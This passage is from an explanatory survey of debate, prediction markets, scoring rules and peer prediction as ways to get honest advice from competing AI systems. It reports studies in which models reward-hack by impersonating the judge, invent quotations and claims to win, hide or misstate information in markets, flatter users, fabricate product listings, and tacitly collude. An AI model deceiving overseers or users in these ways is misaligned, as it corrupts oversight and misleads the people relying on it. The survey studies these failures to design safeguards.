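(the probability that she answers correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a margin that he can shrink by doing more computation. Alice can therefore match the honest payoff only by usually being right. When the conditions for honest arguments nearly always hold, she answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly in every equilibrium in which she commits first.

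Bob can limit Alice's payoff even without stability, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting arguments. A doctor who used it could miss a correct diagnosis that depended on a delicate chain of reasoning. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that resulted from the original definition of stability.

The bound on Bob's computation can also be large. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest payoff is only 1/4,096, so η must be smaller than that. The bound grows with 1/η², which alone contributes a factor of about 17 million. It also grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each split, which is a factor of 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

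Such guarantees also depend on what each AI is trying to achieve. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) considers a debater that judges each strategy by its worst possible result. For the AI that responds, the worst case is an opponent who is always right. It then loses whatever it says, so by this standard it has no reason to look for flaws. The paper gives an example in which such debaters leave many mistakes uncorrected, while debaters that minimise regret (how much worse they do than they could have done) leave few.

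### Tests with human and model judges

Many early experiments hid the evidence from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debates between AIs helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that the judges couldn't read. But a judge without the text gains from anyone who quotes it, so this result doesn't show that debate helps people detect bad reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested a wider range of tasks. Debate did better than *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single AI that argues for a wrong answer half the time. Debate didn't clearly do better than letting the judge answer alone.

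In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge could see the whole problem. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of that model criticised or endorsed the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the first copy, which defended its own solution.

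Elasky and colleagues found that debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. For example, Gemini 3 Flash gained 14 points when it judged Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the other two pairings, debate made no measurable difference. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a general rule. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement over a single critique.

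In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people and a set of AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific topics, and each judge chose between two answers before and after reading the debate. About half of the people started with a false belief about the topic, while the AI judges in the table were not given one in their prompts.

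| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People who questioned a single AI instead didn't improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) similarly found that, for claims about COVID-19, debate produced a gain of 6.9% and a single adviser a loss of 1.3%. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but random guessing would have raised it to 50%, and 57.6% is still a poor basis for a medical decision. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

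Persuasive style can also decide a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective puzzles. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. They rewrote the side accusing the real culprit as often as the side accusing an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so less carefully selected rewrites might have a smaller effect.

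### Training AIs to win debates

These experiments tested existing models, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In one version, the model earned a reward for solutions the judge accepted. In the other, it also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution.

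Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept most of the accuracy it had gained. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The lasting accuracy is probably the more important benefit, because someone who trains an AI on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop.

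The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials, it won almost every debate by writing very long arguments, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. When they also weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solution had misread the problem. Letting the other side reply made the judge more reliable, although both sides still used aggressive rhetoric. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters would learn to exploit the judge by default without such limits. They also caution that debates may be harder to judge on subjects less clear-cut than mathematics.

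### When the debaters belong to companies

In all of these designs, whoever runs the debate also decides what the AIs gain from it. The doctor doesn't have that power over commercial AIs. She can tell two of them to argue against each other, but their makers care about what she prescribes afterwards.

In the earlier example, a doctor chooses between a new drug and no treatment, and each of two companies gets a payoff equal to the sum of 1/3 if her choice is right and 2/3 if she prescribes the drug. Suppose the drug suits 30% of patients. She asks company 1's AI to argue for the drug and company 2's AI to argue against it. One patient has a kidney condition that makes the drug the wrong choice, and both AIs know this.

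If company 2's AI mentions the condition, she doesn't prescribe the drug, and the company gets 1/3. If the AI raises only a weak objection and loses the debate, she prescribes the drug, and the company gets 2/3. Company 2 therefore does better when its AI loses. Company 1 has no reason to mention the condition either, so both companies would keep quiet about it without agreeing to do so in advance.

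The debate can leave the doctor worse off than having no advice. Without advice, she would give the drug to nobody and be right for 70% of patients. If she took each weak objection as a sign that the case for the drug was sound, she would give it to everyone and be right for only 30%. To change this, the prize for winning would have to be worth more than 1/3 to company 2 for each such patient. A laboratory that trains debaters can reward them only for winning, but the doctor would have to offer the company more than its profit on the drug.

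Kenton and colleagues tested a similar case. They told the model to give wrong answers as the solver and to steer the judge towards the wrong verdict as the critic, but still rewarded each role for winning. After training, the solver did not follow its instructions, and its peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate, although the judge was less reliable. A critic told to confirm correct solutions also stopped doing so when attacking them earned more reward. If rewards override instructions this strongly, a doctor's request to argue honestly is unlikely to change the behaviour of an AI that its maker has trained to sell.

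Debate is more promising when the companies sell rival drugs. Take the two makers who care twice as much about sales as about patients. If the AI from the maker of drug 1 wrongly recommends drug 1, the maker of drug 2 gets a utility of 0 if the doctor believes it and 1 if its own AI exposes the error. The maker of drug 2 also has a reason to attack correct recommendations of drug 1, since a successful attack would raise its utility from 1/3 to 2/3. But the maker of drug 1 would gain by refuting the attack.

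In ordinary conversation without commitment, each AI could argue for its maker's drug in the same way for every patient. Debate can change this if the AIs can narrow their dispute to a fact that the judge can check herself, such as a kidney test result, because an AI with a false case can't produce the same result as one with a true case. When a dispute ends in a checkable fact, debate can therefore partly replace the commitment that the earlier guarantees relied on.

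If all the available companies profit from the same drug, the doctor's hospital could run its own critic, such as an openly available model that it trains to find errors. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a single critique from it might be enough. But the critic would have to be better than the doctor at spotting bad advice, and she would have to check its claims.

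## Prediction markets and payment for accurate reports

In a debate, an AI earns its reward by persuading the judge. The doctor's hospital could instead wait to see what happens to the patient, then pay each AI according to how accurate its forecast was. This would work without anyone judging an argument, but only if the hospital could observe the outcome.

### Making the honest report the best-paid one

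A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. It is *proper* if a forecaster maximizes its expected payment by reporting what it believes.

Some reasonable-looking rules aren't proper. Suppose an AI reports a probability *r* that drug B suits the patient, and the hospital pays it *r* dollars if B suits and 1 − *r* dollars if it doesn't. An AI that believes the probability is 0.8 expects $0.68 from reporting 0.8 and $0.80 from reporting 1, so it will exaggerate.

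The logarithmic rule pays *b* ln *r* if B suits and *b* ln(1 − *r*) if it doesn't, where *b* sets the size of the payments. Both amounts are negative, but the hospital can add a fixed fee without changing the incentives. An AI that believes the probability is *p* expects

*b*[*p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*)].

As *r* rises, this changes at the rate *b*[*p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)], which is positive when *r* is below *p* and negative when it is above. The expected payment is therefore highest at *r* = *p*. Any other report lowers it by

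*b*[*p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*))].

This is how much a lie costs the AI on average. If the genetic panel points to B, *p* is 0.8. With *b* = $100, reporting 0.5 then costs about $19, and reporting 0.2 costs about $83.

### A market as a chain of payments

If the hospital paid several AIs separately, it would pay many times for the same information. Robin Hanson's *market scoring rule*, described in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009), avoids this. The sponsor posts a first estimate, and any trader may replace the current estimate with its own. The trader pays the score of the estimate it replaces and receives the score of the new one, so it profits only if its estimate is better than the one it replaced.

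Suppose the hospital starts the estimate that B suits at 0.5, with *b* = $100. The first AI has read the panel, which points to B, and moves the estimate to 0.8. It earns 100 ln(0.8/0.5) = $47 if B suits and loses 100 ln(0.5/0.2) = $92 if not, so its expected profit is $19. A second AI has the result of an equally reliable examination, which also points to B and errs independently of the panel. It infers the panel's result from the new estimate and moves the estimate to 0.94. It earns $16 if B suits and loses $122 if not.

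In real markets, traders usually do this by buying and selling shares. A share pays $1 if B suits, and a formula sets its price, which is the current estimate of the probability that B suits. The first AI would buy about 139 shares for $92 and make the same profit or loss.

The intermediate scores cancel, so the hospital's bill depends only on the first and last estimates. If B suits, the hospital pays 100 ln(0.94/0.5) = $63 in total. The last estimate can't exceed 1, so the hospital never loses more than 100 ln 2 = $69, however many AIs trade. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes this maximum as the sponsor's initial subsidy. A larger *b* makes the price harder to move but raises the maximum loss in proportion.

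An AI that trades only once does best by trading honestly, but one that can trade again may earn more by waiting. Suppose a drug works only if a patient has two gene variants, each present in half of patients, and each of two AIs can test for one. The market price starts at 0.25, the probability that the drug works. If the first AI finds its variant, it expects to earn $14 by moving the price to 0.5. If it waits and the second AI trades honestly, the price goes to 0.5 half the time, and the first AI can then earn $69 by moving it to 1, so waiting earns it $35 on average.

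*Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) notes that honest trading is an equilibrium, even for forward-looking traders, if their information is independent once the outcome is known. This condition holds for the panel and the examination but not for the two variants.

### When the price must reach the truth

In 2012, Michael Ostrovsky proved that delays and bluffs of this kind can't keep information out of the price forever if the market trades a *separable* security. A *security* is anything whose payoff depends on the state of the world, such as the share in drug B. According to *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024), he showed that if the security is separable and trading continues for infinitely many periods, the market aggregates the traders' information in every Nash equilibrium.

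A security is not separable if, for some starting beliefs and some price, every trader's expectation equals the price whatever it has observed, even though the security might be worth something else. In the earlier example of two random bits, a share that pays $1 when the bits differ is not separable, because both traders value it at $0.50 whichever bit they see and have no reason to trade at that price. A share that pays $1 only when both bits are 1 is separable. As long as the price of a separable security is uninformative, at least one trader could have information that makes a trade profitable, so the price can't settle there.

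*Designing Informative Securities* (2012) extends the theorem to markets with several securities and states that separability is necessary as well as sufficient. A sponsor can therefore sometimes fix a bad market by changing the securities it offers. If the hospital also sold a share on each bit, each AI could profit by revealing its own bit.

The theorem assumes that traders reason perfectly, care only about their trading profits, and already have their information. If traders must pay for information, some securities can fail to aggregate it even when the cost is low, according to *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*.

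### When language models trade

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested the theorem on language models. Three AIs took turns trading a share that paid £1 if a company's profits exceeded a target and £0 otherwise. Whether they did depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in one country would exceed a million. Each AI knew only some of the facts, but together they knew all three.

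Galanis used eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, in twelve teams. The first wave had 1,772 markets, each lasting three, six or nine rounds. The prompts listed how various trades would change the price, so the models didn't have to work out the pricing formula.

In the first three of the four information structures, each trader knew one fact. In the fourth and hardest, each knew the two facts that belonged to the other traders. The table shows how the price would move if each trader honestly traded to its own belief, and how the markets ended.

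| Structure | Share pays if | True facts | Honest prices after each trade | Median probability on the right answer | Ended within 0.1 of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two are "yes" | Three "yes" | 0.75, 1, 1 | Almost 1 | 68.5% |
| Medium | All three are "yes" | Two "yes", then "no" | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | Almost 1 | 69.3% |
| Hard | All three are "yes" | Three "yes" | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 | 44.0% |
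| Very hard | Exactly two are "yes" | Three "yes" | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 18.7% |

All four securities are separable, so the theory predicts success in every row. The experiment had at most nine rounds instead of infinitely many, but honest traders would have needed only three.

The very hard structure requires traders to learn from a price that doesn't move. All three facts are "yes", and each trader sees two of them. The first trader sees the second and third facts but doesn't know the first, so it sets the price at 0.5. The others can infer that the two facts it saw aren't both "no", because it would then have set the price at 0. The second trader, which sees the first and third facts, also leaves the price at 0.5. If the third fact had been "no", it could have worked out that the second was "yes" and moved the price to 1. The third trader, which sees the first two facts, can therefore infer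 that the third is also "yes" and that the share is worthless. Most teams missed this inference. Galanis compares the result with experiments on people, who seldom manage more than two steps of such reasoning.

Some markets also failed much worse than the medians suggest. In the very hard structure, 30.3% of markets ended with a price within 0.1 of the wrong answer. Traders lost an average of £46 each, although honest trading would have earned them an average of £25 each. The sponsor, who would normally expect to pay for the information, received the money they lost. Real companies would presumably stop trading on those terms.

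Letting the traders post public comments had no detectable effect on accuracy, although three truthful comments would have settled each question. Longer markets didn't help either, nor did prompts telling the traders to consider future rounds. The experiment was large enough to detect fairly small average effects of comments, but it could have missed a modest effect of the prompts. In a second wave of 1,728 markets, Galanis told the traders what had happened in the first, and accuracy still didn't improve.

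In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share with a final price within 0.1 of the truth rose to 80.6% in the easy structure, 100% in the medium one and 51.4% in the hard one. In the very hard structure it was 16.7%, no better than before. Only 10.4% of the very hard markets were confidently wrong, but 66.0% ended close to 0.5. A price near 0.5 is less dangerous to rely on than a confident error, but no more informative. Companies have released stronger models since, so the result may already be out of date.

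The traders' messages help explain why comments didn't work. Each trader also wrote a private justification, which averaged 83.5 words, while its public comment averaged 40. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the trader's information, withheld it or stated the opposite. Withholding and lying were more common in the harder structures and among traders who had read the earlier results, including the finding that comments had no effect on accuracy.

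This concealment wasn't well planned. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, and traders were more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when they knew the market would last nine. The first two traders didn't become noticeably more open on their own last turn, when honesty could no longer reduce their profits. Prompting traders to think ahead had no clear effect on lying. The models had no motive to hide information beyond their trading profits, and they often hid it when doing so gained them nothing.

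### A trader that also wants the sale

The maker of drug A has a motive outside the market because it gains *G* dollars if the doctor prescribes A. She prescribes B if the price is above 0.5 and A otherwise. Suppose the company's AI knows that the panel points to B and makes the last trade before she decides.

An honest trade would leave the price at 0.8. If the AI leaves it at 0.5, she prescribes A, and the company gives up the $19.27 that an honest trade would have earned on average. Lying is therefore worthwhile whenever *G* exceeds $19.27. The cost is the same if another trader has already moved the price to 0.8 and the AI has to move it back to 0.5.

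The hospital can raise the cost of lying by increasing *b*. If *G*, the company's gain from the lie, is $500, *b* has to be at least $2,594, and the hospital's maximum loss rises to about $1,800 per patient. An honest AI that moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 earns on average exactly what it would lose by leaving the price at 0.5. In this example, the hospital must therefore pay an average of $500 per patient for the panel's result, the same amount the company would have made from the lie.

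Lying is harder to deter when the evidence barely favors one drug. If it put B's chances at 0.55, the same lie would cost only $13 even with the larger *b*. Near 0.5, the cost is about 2*b*(*p* − 0.5)², so the hospital has to quadruple *b* to halve the range of cases in which lying pays. But lies in these cases also do less damage. At 0.55, prescribing A would lower the chance of choosing the right drug only from 55% to 45%.

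A rival can help, as it did when the doctor consulted both makers. If the maker of B has read the same panel and can trade again, it can move the price back to 0.8 and earn a trading profit as well as a sale. Each further attempt to hold the price down costs the maker of A another $19 at the original *b*. But this protection disappears if everyone knows when the market closes and the maker of A trades last.

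### Paying for forecasts about actions not taken

In the examples so far, the hospital could find out which drug suited the patient regardless of what the doctor prescribed. Usually it learns only whether the patient recovered on the drug the doctor chose. A *decision market* therefore runs a separate market for each action the doctor could take, to forecast what would happen if she took it. The doctor picks an action after seeing the prices, and the hospital cancels all trades in the markets for the other actions.

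This gives even an AI with no stake in the prescription a reason to lie. Suppose the prices give an 80% chance of recovery on A and 50% on B. The last trader, an AI, knows that A's price is right but that B's true chance is 70%. If it corrects only B's price, the doctor still prescribes A, the hospital cancels the trade and the AI earns nothing. If it also pushes A's price down to 69%, the doctor prescribes B. With *b* = $100, the AI then expects to earn $8.23 from its accurate forecast about B. It loses nothing on its false forecast about A, because nobody finds out what A would have done.

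Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied the natural decision rule of taking the action with the highest forecast chance of success. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule gives a single expert good incentives under this decision rule, but they constructed an asymmetric one that does. They also found that an agent can always benefit from exaggerating when several agents trade with an automated market maker.

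In *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) remedy this by giving every action some chance of being chosen. The hospital then divides each payment by the probability that the action taken had of being chosen. Suppose the doctor follows the higher price for 95% of patients and gives the other drug to 5%, chosen at random. A forecast about the less favoured drug is paid for only one patient in twenty, but the payment is twenty times as large, so on average every forecast is paid as if its drug were always chosen. The AI in the example can now earn its $8.23 by reporting honestly, and pushing A's price down to 69% would cost it about $3.

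*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that such a rule can come close to always choosing the best-looking action, but the closer it comes, the larger the rare payments get. At 5%, the hospital could lose 20 × $69, or almost $1,400, on one patient, and at 1% nearly $7,000. The doctor must also give some patients the drug that looks worse. That might be acceptable in a clinical trial, but it would be hard to justify when the evidence clearly favours one drug.

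Another option is to ask one expert for a recommendation and pay it according to the result. If an AI earns a bonus whenever the patient recovers, it has a reason to recommend the better drug, and nobody needs to know what the other drug would have done. An outside stake can still outweigh the bonus. If A raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points and the company makes $500 more from B, the bonus would have to exceed $5,000 per recovery.

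### When nobody can check the answer

For some questions, such as whether an AI's summary of a patient's history is fair, the hospital never observes an outcome, or observes it too late. In these cases, it can use *peer prediction*, which pays each AI according to how well its answer helps predict another AI's answer.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this to language models. A third model, the "expert", estimates the probability of one AI's answer twice, before and after seeing the other AI's answer. The AI whose answer it saw receives

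ln(probability after) − ln(probability before).

Suppose two AIs each have a separate test that identifies the right drug 80% of the time, and the tests err independently. The tests agree on 68% of patients. If both AIs are honest, seeing one answer "B" raises the expert's probability that the other will answer "B" from 0.5 to 0.68. With payments scaled by $100, an honest AI earns an average of $6.63 per patient. If one AI always answered "B" while the other stayed honest, it would lose an average of $6.94. If it reported the opposite of its test result, it would lose about $20.

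So honesty is an equilibrium, but not the only one. If both AIs always answer "A", the expert predicts each answer with certainty and both earn zero. An AI that switched to honesty would still earn zero, because its answer can't improve a prediction that is already certain. Qiu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium pays any participant more than the honest one does, provided everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Others may pay as much. For example, if both AIs always swapped the names of the drugs and the expert knew it, they would earn the same $6.63 as they would by being honest. A few questions with known answers would expose the swap.

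Outside stakes matter here too. If a doctor prescribes drug A by default, two companies that both profit from A would gladly give up $7 per patient to keep the doctor from learning anything.

Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for participants with different starting beliefs, but it requires many of them. The number needed depends on how much one answer can reveal about another and how far the participants' beliefs differ. If these two quantities add up to 1 and there are two possible answers, it takes about 626 AIs and as many experts to guarantee with 95% probability that no participant can gain more than 0.1 by lying.

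Their experiments used far fewer. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using SmolLM-135M, a model about one-sixtieth its size, as the expert. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

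The scores also separated honest from deceptive models better when the expert was much weaker than the models. Model judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself and relies on the answer it sees, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and gets a lower score.

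Despite these results, the scores aren't a reliable check on any one answer. Depending on the pairing of expert and participant, the honest copy of a model outscored the deceptive copy on 44% to 81% of questions. The correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct was never above 0.2, and was negative with the two largest experts. When scores were averaged over whole subjects, their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but 0.02 in the humanities. Peer prediction also can't distinguish a truth the AIs share from an error they share, which is a problem if different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes.

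It can also fail when many participants lie. In a test with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest copies scored higher than deceptive ones when only one copy was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. A much smaller expert was less prone to this failure, though its results were mixed when three of the four copies lied. The theorems don't cover such cases, because they show only that no participant gains by lying alone.

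## When providers collude or compete for attention

AI companies earn money from subscriptions, usage fees and advertising, but Collina and colleagues' theorems don't account for this income. The theorems also consider only what one company could gain by changing its own AI, not what several could gain by acting together. Both the pursuit of income and coordination between companies can make competition harmful to the user.

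### Income from being chosen

A fee for being chosen does no harm by itself. Suppose the doctor picks the AI that would serve her best and pays its maker a subscription. The proof for the contract game relies on each company being able to switch to the AI that an aligned provider would deploy. A company that wins her by switching now also gains the fee, and her current provider would keep the fee if it switched. No company has less reason to switch than before, so her guarantee still holds.

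A company whose income depends on use can lose money by making its AI more helpful. If it shows an advertisement beside every answer, for example, it earns less from an AI that settles a question in one exchange than from one that takes five. If switching to the most helpful AI would cost each company up to *g* in income, the doctor's guarantee falls by up to *g* times the sum of the weights in the market alignment condition, just as it does when companies ignore possible gains smaller than *g*.

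A bigger problem arises if the user doesn't choose by her true utility. Suppose many doctors put each question to two AIs and follow whichever answer they like better. Both AIs know which of two drugs is better, while a doctor's first guess is right 60% of the time. An honest AI names the better drug, and a flattering one confirms the doctor's guess. When the answers conflict, 70% of doctors prefer the one that confirms their guess. When the answers agree, the doctors split evenly.

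| AI 1 | AI 2 | Share of doctors who follow AI 1 | Patients who get the better drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 50% | 100% |
| Flattering | Honest | 58% | 72% |
| Honest | Flattering | 42% | 72% |
| Flattering | Flattering | 50% | 60% |

If the companies care only about their share of doctors, each does better by flattering them, whatever the other does. When both flatter, they end up with the same shares as two honest companies would, and only the patients are worse off.

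Companies that care about patients as well as fees may also flatter doctors. Suppose each company gets 1 for every patient who receives the better drug, as the doctors do, plus a fee *F* each time a doctor follows its AI. Flattery brings a company an extra 0.08*F* per question in fees. Against an honest rival, it also loses the company 0.28 per question through worse treatment, so the company gains overall only if *F* is above 3.5. Against a flattering rival, the loss is only 0.12, so the company gains if *F* is above 1.5. If *F* is between 1.5 and 3.5, two honest companies would both stay honest, but if one started to flatter, the other would have a reason to follow.

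The result depends on the invented figure of 70%. If fewer than half of the doctors preferred the flattering answer, a provider would attract more of them by being honest.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to win over an audience and measured how truthful they remained. The models wrote product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news articles, under instructions to stay truthful. For each of 1,024 items per task, a model wrote competing messages, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

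GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new items. The table gives the results of the second method, counting misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
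| Elections | Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, but often from a low base. The 188.6% increase in disinformation cited in the abstract is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. In sales, the Qwen model produced about four more misleading pitches in 1,024. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs gains and harms from different training runs, so no single model produced both figures.

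The harm depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies, the trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populism rose by 18% and 19% on average. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

Real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. The training therefore made the pitches more appealing, though the comparison doesn't show that false claims were the reason. El and Zou also point out that real users, unlike their simulated ones, can use outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims.

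A later experiment found a much larger effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two Qwen models to play the prosecutor in historical London trials. Each model was rewarded according to how far it moved a simulated juror towards conviction. The prosecutor had to work from a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to detect. With an initially sceptical juror, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the other. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

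Honest methods such as logical argument also swayed the juror, but the reward didn't distinguish them from invention. The trained models also became worse at recognising their own inventions, so asking the model to check itself would be a weak safeguard. The best remedy Wei and colleagues found combined guidance on honest persuasion, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for dishonest methods, but only whoever trains the model can apply it. The prosecutor had no rival in this experiment, so a reward for persuasion was enough to produce the effect. Similarly, *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training bargaining agents for their own gain made them more effective but less honest, although nothing in the reward favoured deception.

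Dishonesty doesn't always help agents compete, however. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten AI agents competed for approval points, and those that made the fewest harmful choices finished at the top. Nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices. The agents made such choices about 37% of the time whether ahead or behind, so they didn't respond to an incentive that favoured good behaviour. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that explicit permission to deceive made bidding agents lie more often but not win more often. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), training one model towards business goals raised its rate of deception only from 21% to between 23% and 25%, which the paper treats as suggestive. Competition for approval therefore seems most dangerous where a false answer is attractive and hard to recognise.

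### Claims that buyers cannot check

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated marketplace, built from real product catalogues, in which AI merchants wrote listings and competed for buyers. Although the merchants were told to be honest, their fabrication rates were between 63% and 80% under competitive pressure. Merchants with distinctive products rarely invented features, but those selling the same goods as their rivals often did.

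AI buyers gave little protection against false listings. When four models chose between an accurate listing and one with a single invented feature, each picked the false one about 80% of the time or more.

The platform in this market can't check the claims, but it sees complaints. Yang and colleagues' remedy lowers a merchant's reputation *r*, on a scale from 0 to 1, by

*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

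in each round. Here *D* is the complaint rate and *c* sets the overall severity. The tolerance τ forgives the complaints that satisfied buyers make by mistake. The factor λ makes the penalty heavier for trusted merchants, whose claims buyers question less. In the simulations, τ was about 0.075 and λ about 3.6. A merchant with complaints from 5% of buyers lost nothing. At 10%, the penalty was 0.025*c* for a merchant with no reputation and 4.6 times as much for one with a perfect reputation.

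Merchants with lower reputations reached fewer buyers. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, but lost 9% of their sales under a strong flat penalty. Reduced reach alone barely changed what merchants wrote. They fabricated less only when prompted, after their reputation had fallen, to watch their sales and reconsider their recent behaviour. When this prompt was also kept in their memory, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for the two worst models, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

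So the penalty works partly by moving buyers away from dishonest merchants. Its effect on the merchants' behavior depends on how their companies set them up, and a company that tunes its AI for profit would have a reason to make it respond to the penalty. The penalty also requires a platform that controls how many buyers each merchant reaches. Such a platform can be part of the protocol if merchants must accept its rules to sell there. A doctor who deals directly with AI companies has no such platform, but a group of hospitals that buys AI services together could create one. Yang and colleagues leave collusion among merchants to future work.

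Random audits are another option if someone can eventually establish the right answer. In the flattery example, an auditor who checks 1% of answers would have to charge a company more than 20 times the fee for each wrong answer found. A flattering AI is wrong in 40% of cases, so the expected charge would then exceed the 0.08*F* that the company earns from flattery. The auditor would have to tolerate some mistakes, as the platform does with complaints, because honest AIs also make them. The auditor would also need the power to collect the charge, through either a contract the company has signed or a regulator.

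Advertising can mislead even an AI that works for the user. In a simulated shop with 20 tasks, *CAVEAT* (2026) tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol as the user's shopping agent. The agent made the best purchase every time when the shop did nothing to steer it. Sponsored placement alone reduced this rate to 63.3%, and a ranking that favoured certain products reduced it to 75%. With all eight steering techniques, the rate was 51.7%. The agent had no stake in the purchase, so the bias came from what it read, as in the Mount Sinai experiment.

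One fix is for the company to keep advertisements out of the model's prompt and display them separately from its answers. The results without advertising suggest that this would remove the immediate effect. But a doctor can't see the prompt, so she would need an outside inspector to confirm that the advertisements were left out. The company could also still train the model to favour an advertiser.

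Model suppliers can impose their own limits. OpenAI rejected the election task when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through its service, but they found no comparable restriction on training models for sales or social media.

### Companies that hold back together

Companies that meet repeatedly can both keep silent even when they would both talk in a single encounter. In the earlier example of two hospitals and an infection with 11 strains, personalised deployment gave each company 2/3 if both kept silent and 1/3 if both told their favoured hospitals the strain. A company that told alone got 1, so in a single encounter both told.

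Now suppose the companies release new models every year and value next year's payoff at δ times this year's. Each keeps silent as long as the other does, and tells its favoured hospital every year once the other has broken the silence. Permanent silence is worth

(2/3) / (1 − δ)

to each company. Breaking it brings 1 this year and 1/3 in every later year, which is worth

1 + (δ/3) / (1 − δ).

Staying silent is at least as good as breaking the silence whenever δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.9, staying silent is worth 6.67 and breaking the silence is worth 4. If the companies stay silent, each hospital gets 0.1 a year instead of 1, which the theorem on personalised deployment guarantees only for a single encounter. The companies need no explicit agreement, since each only has to observe what the other does.

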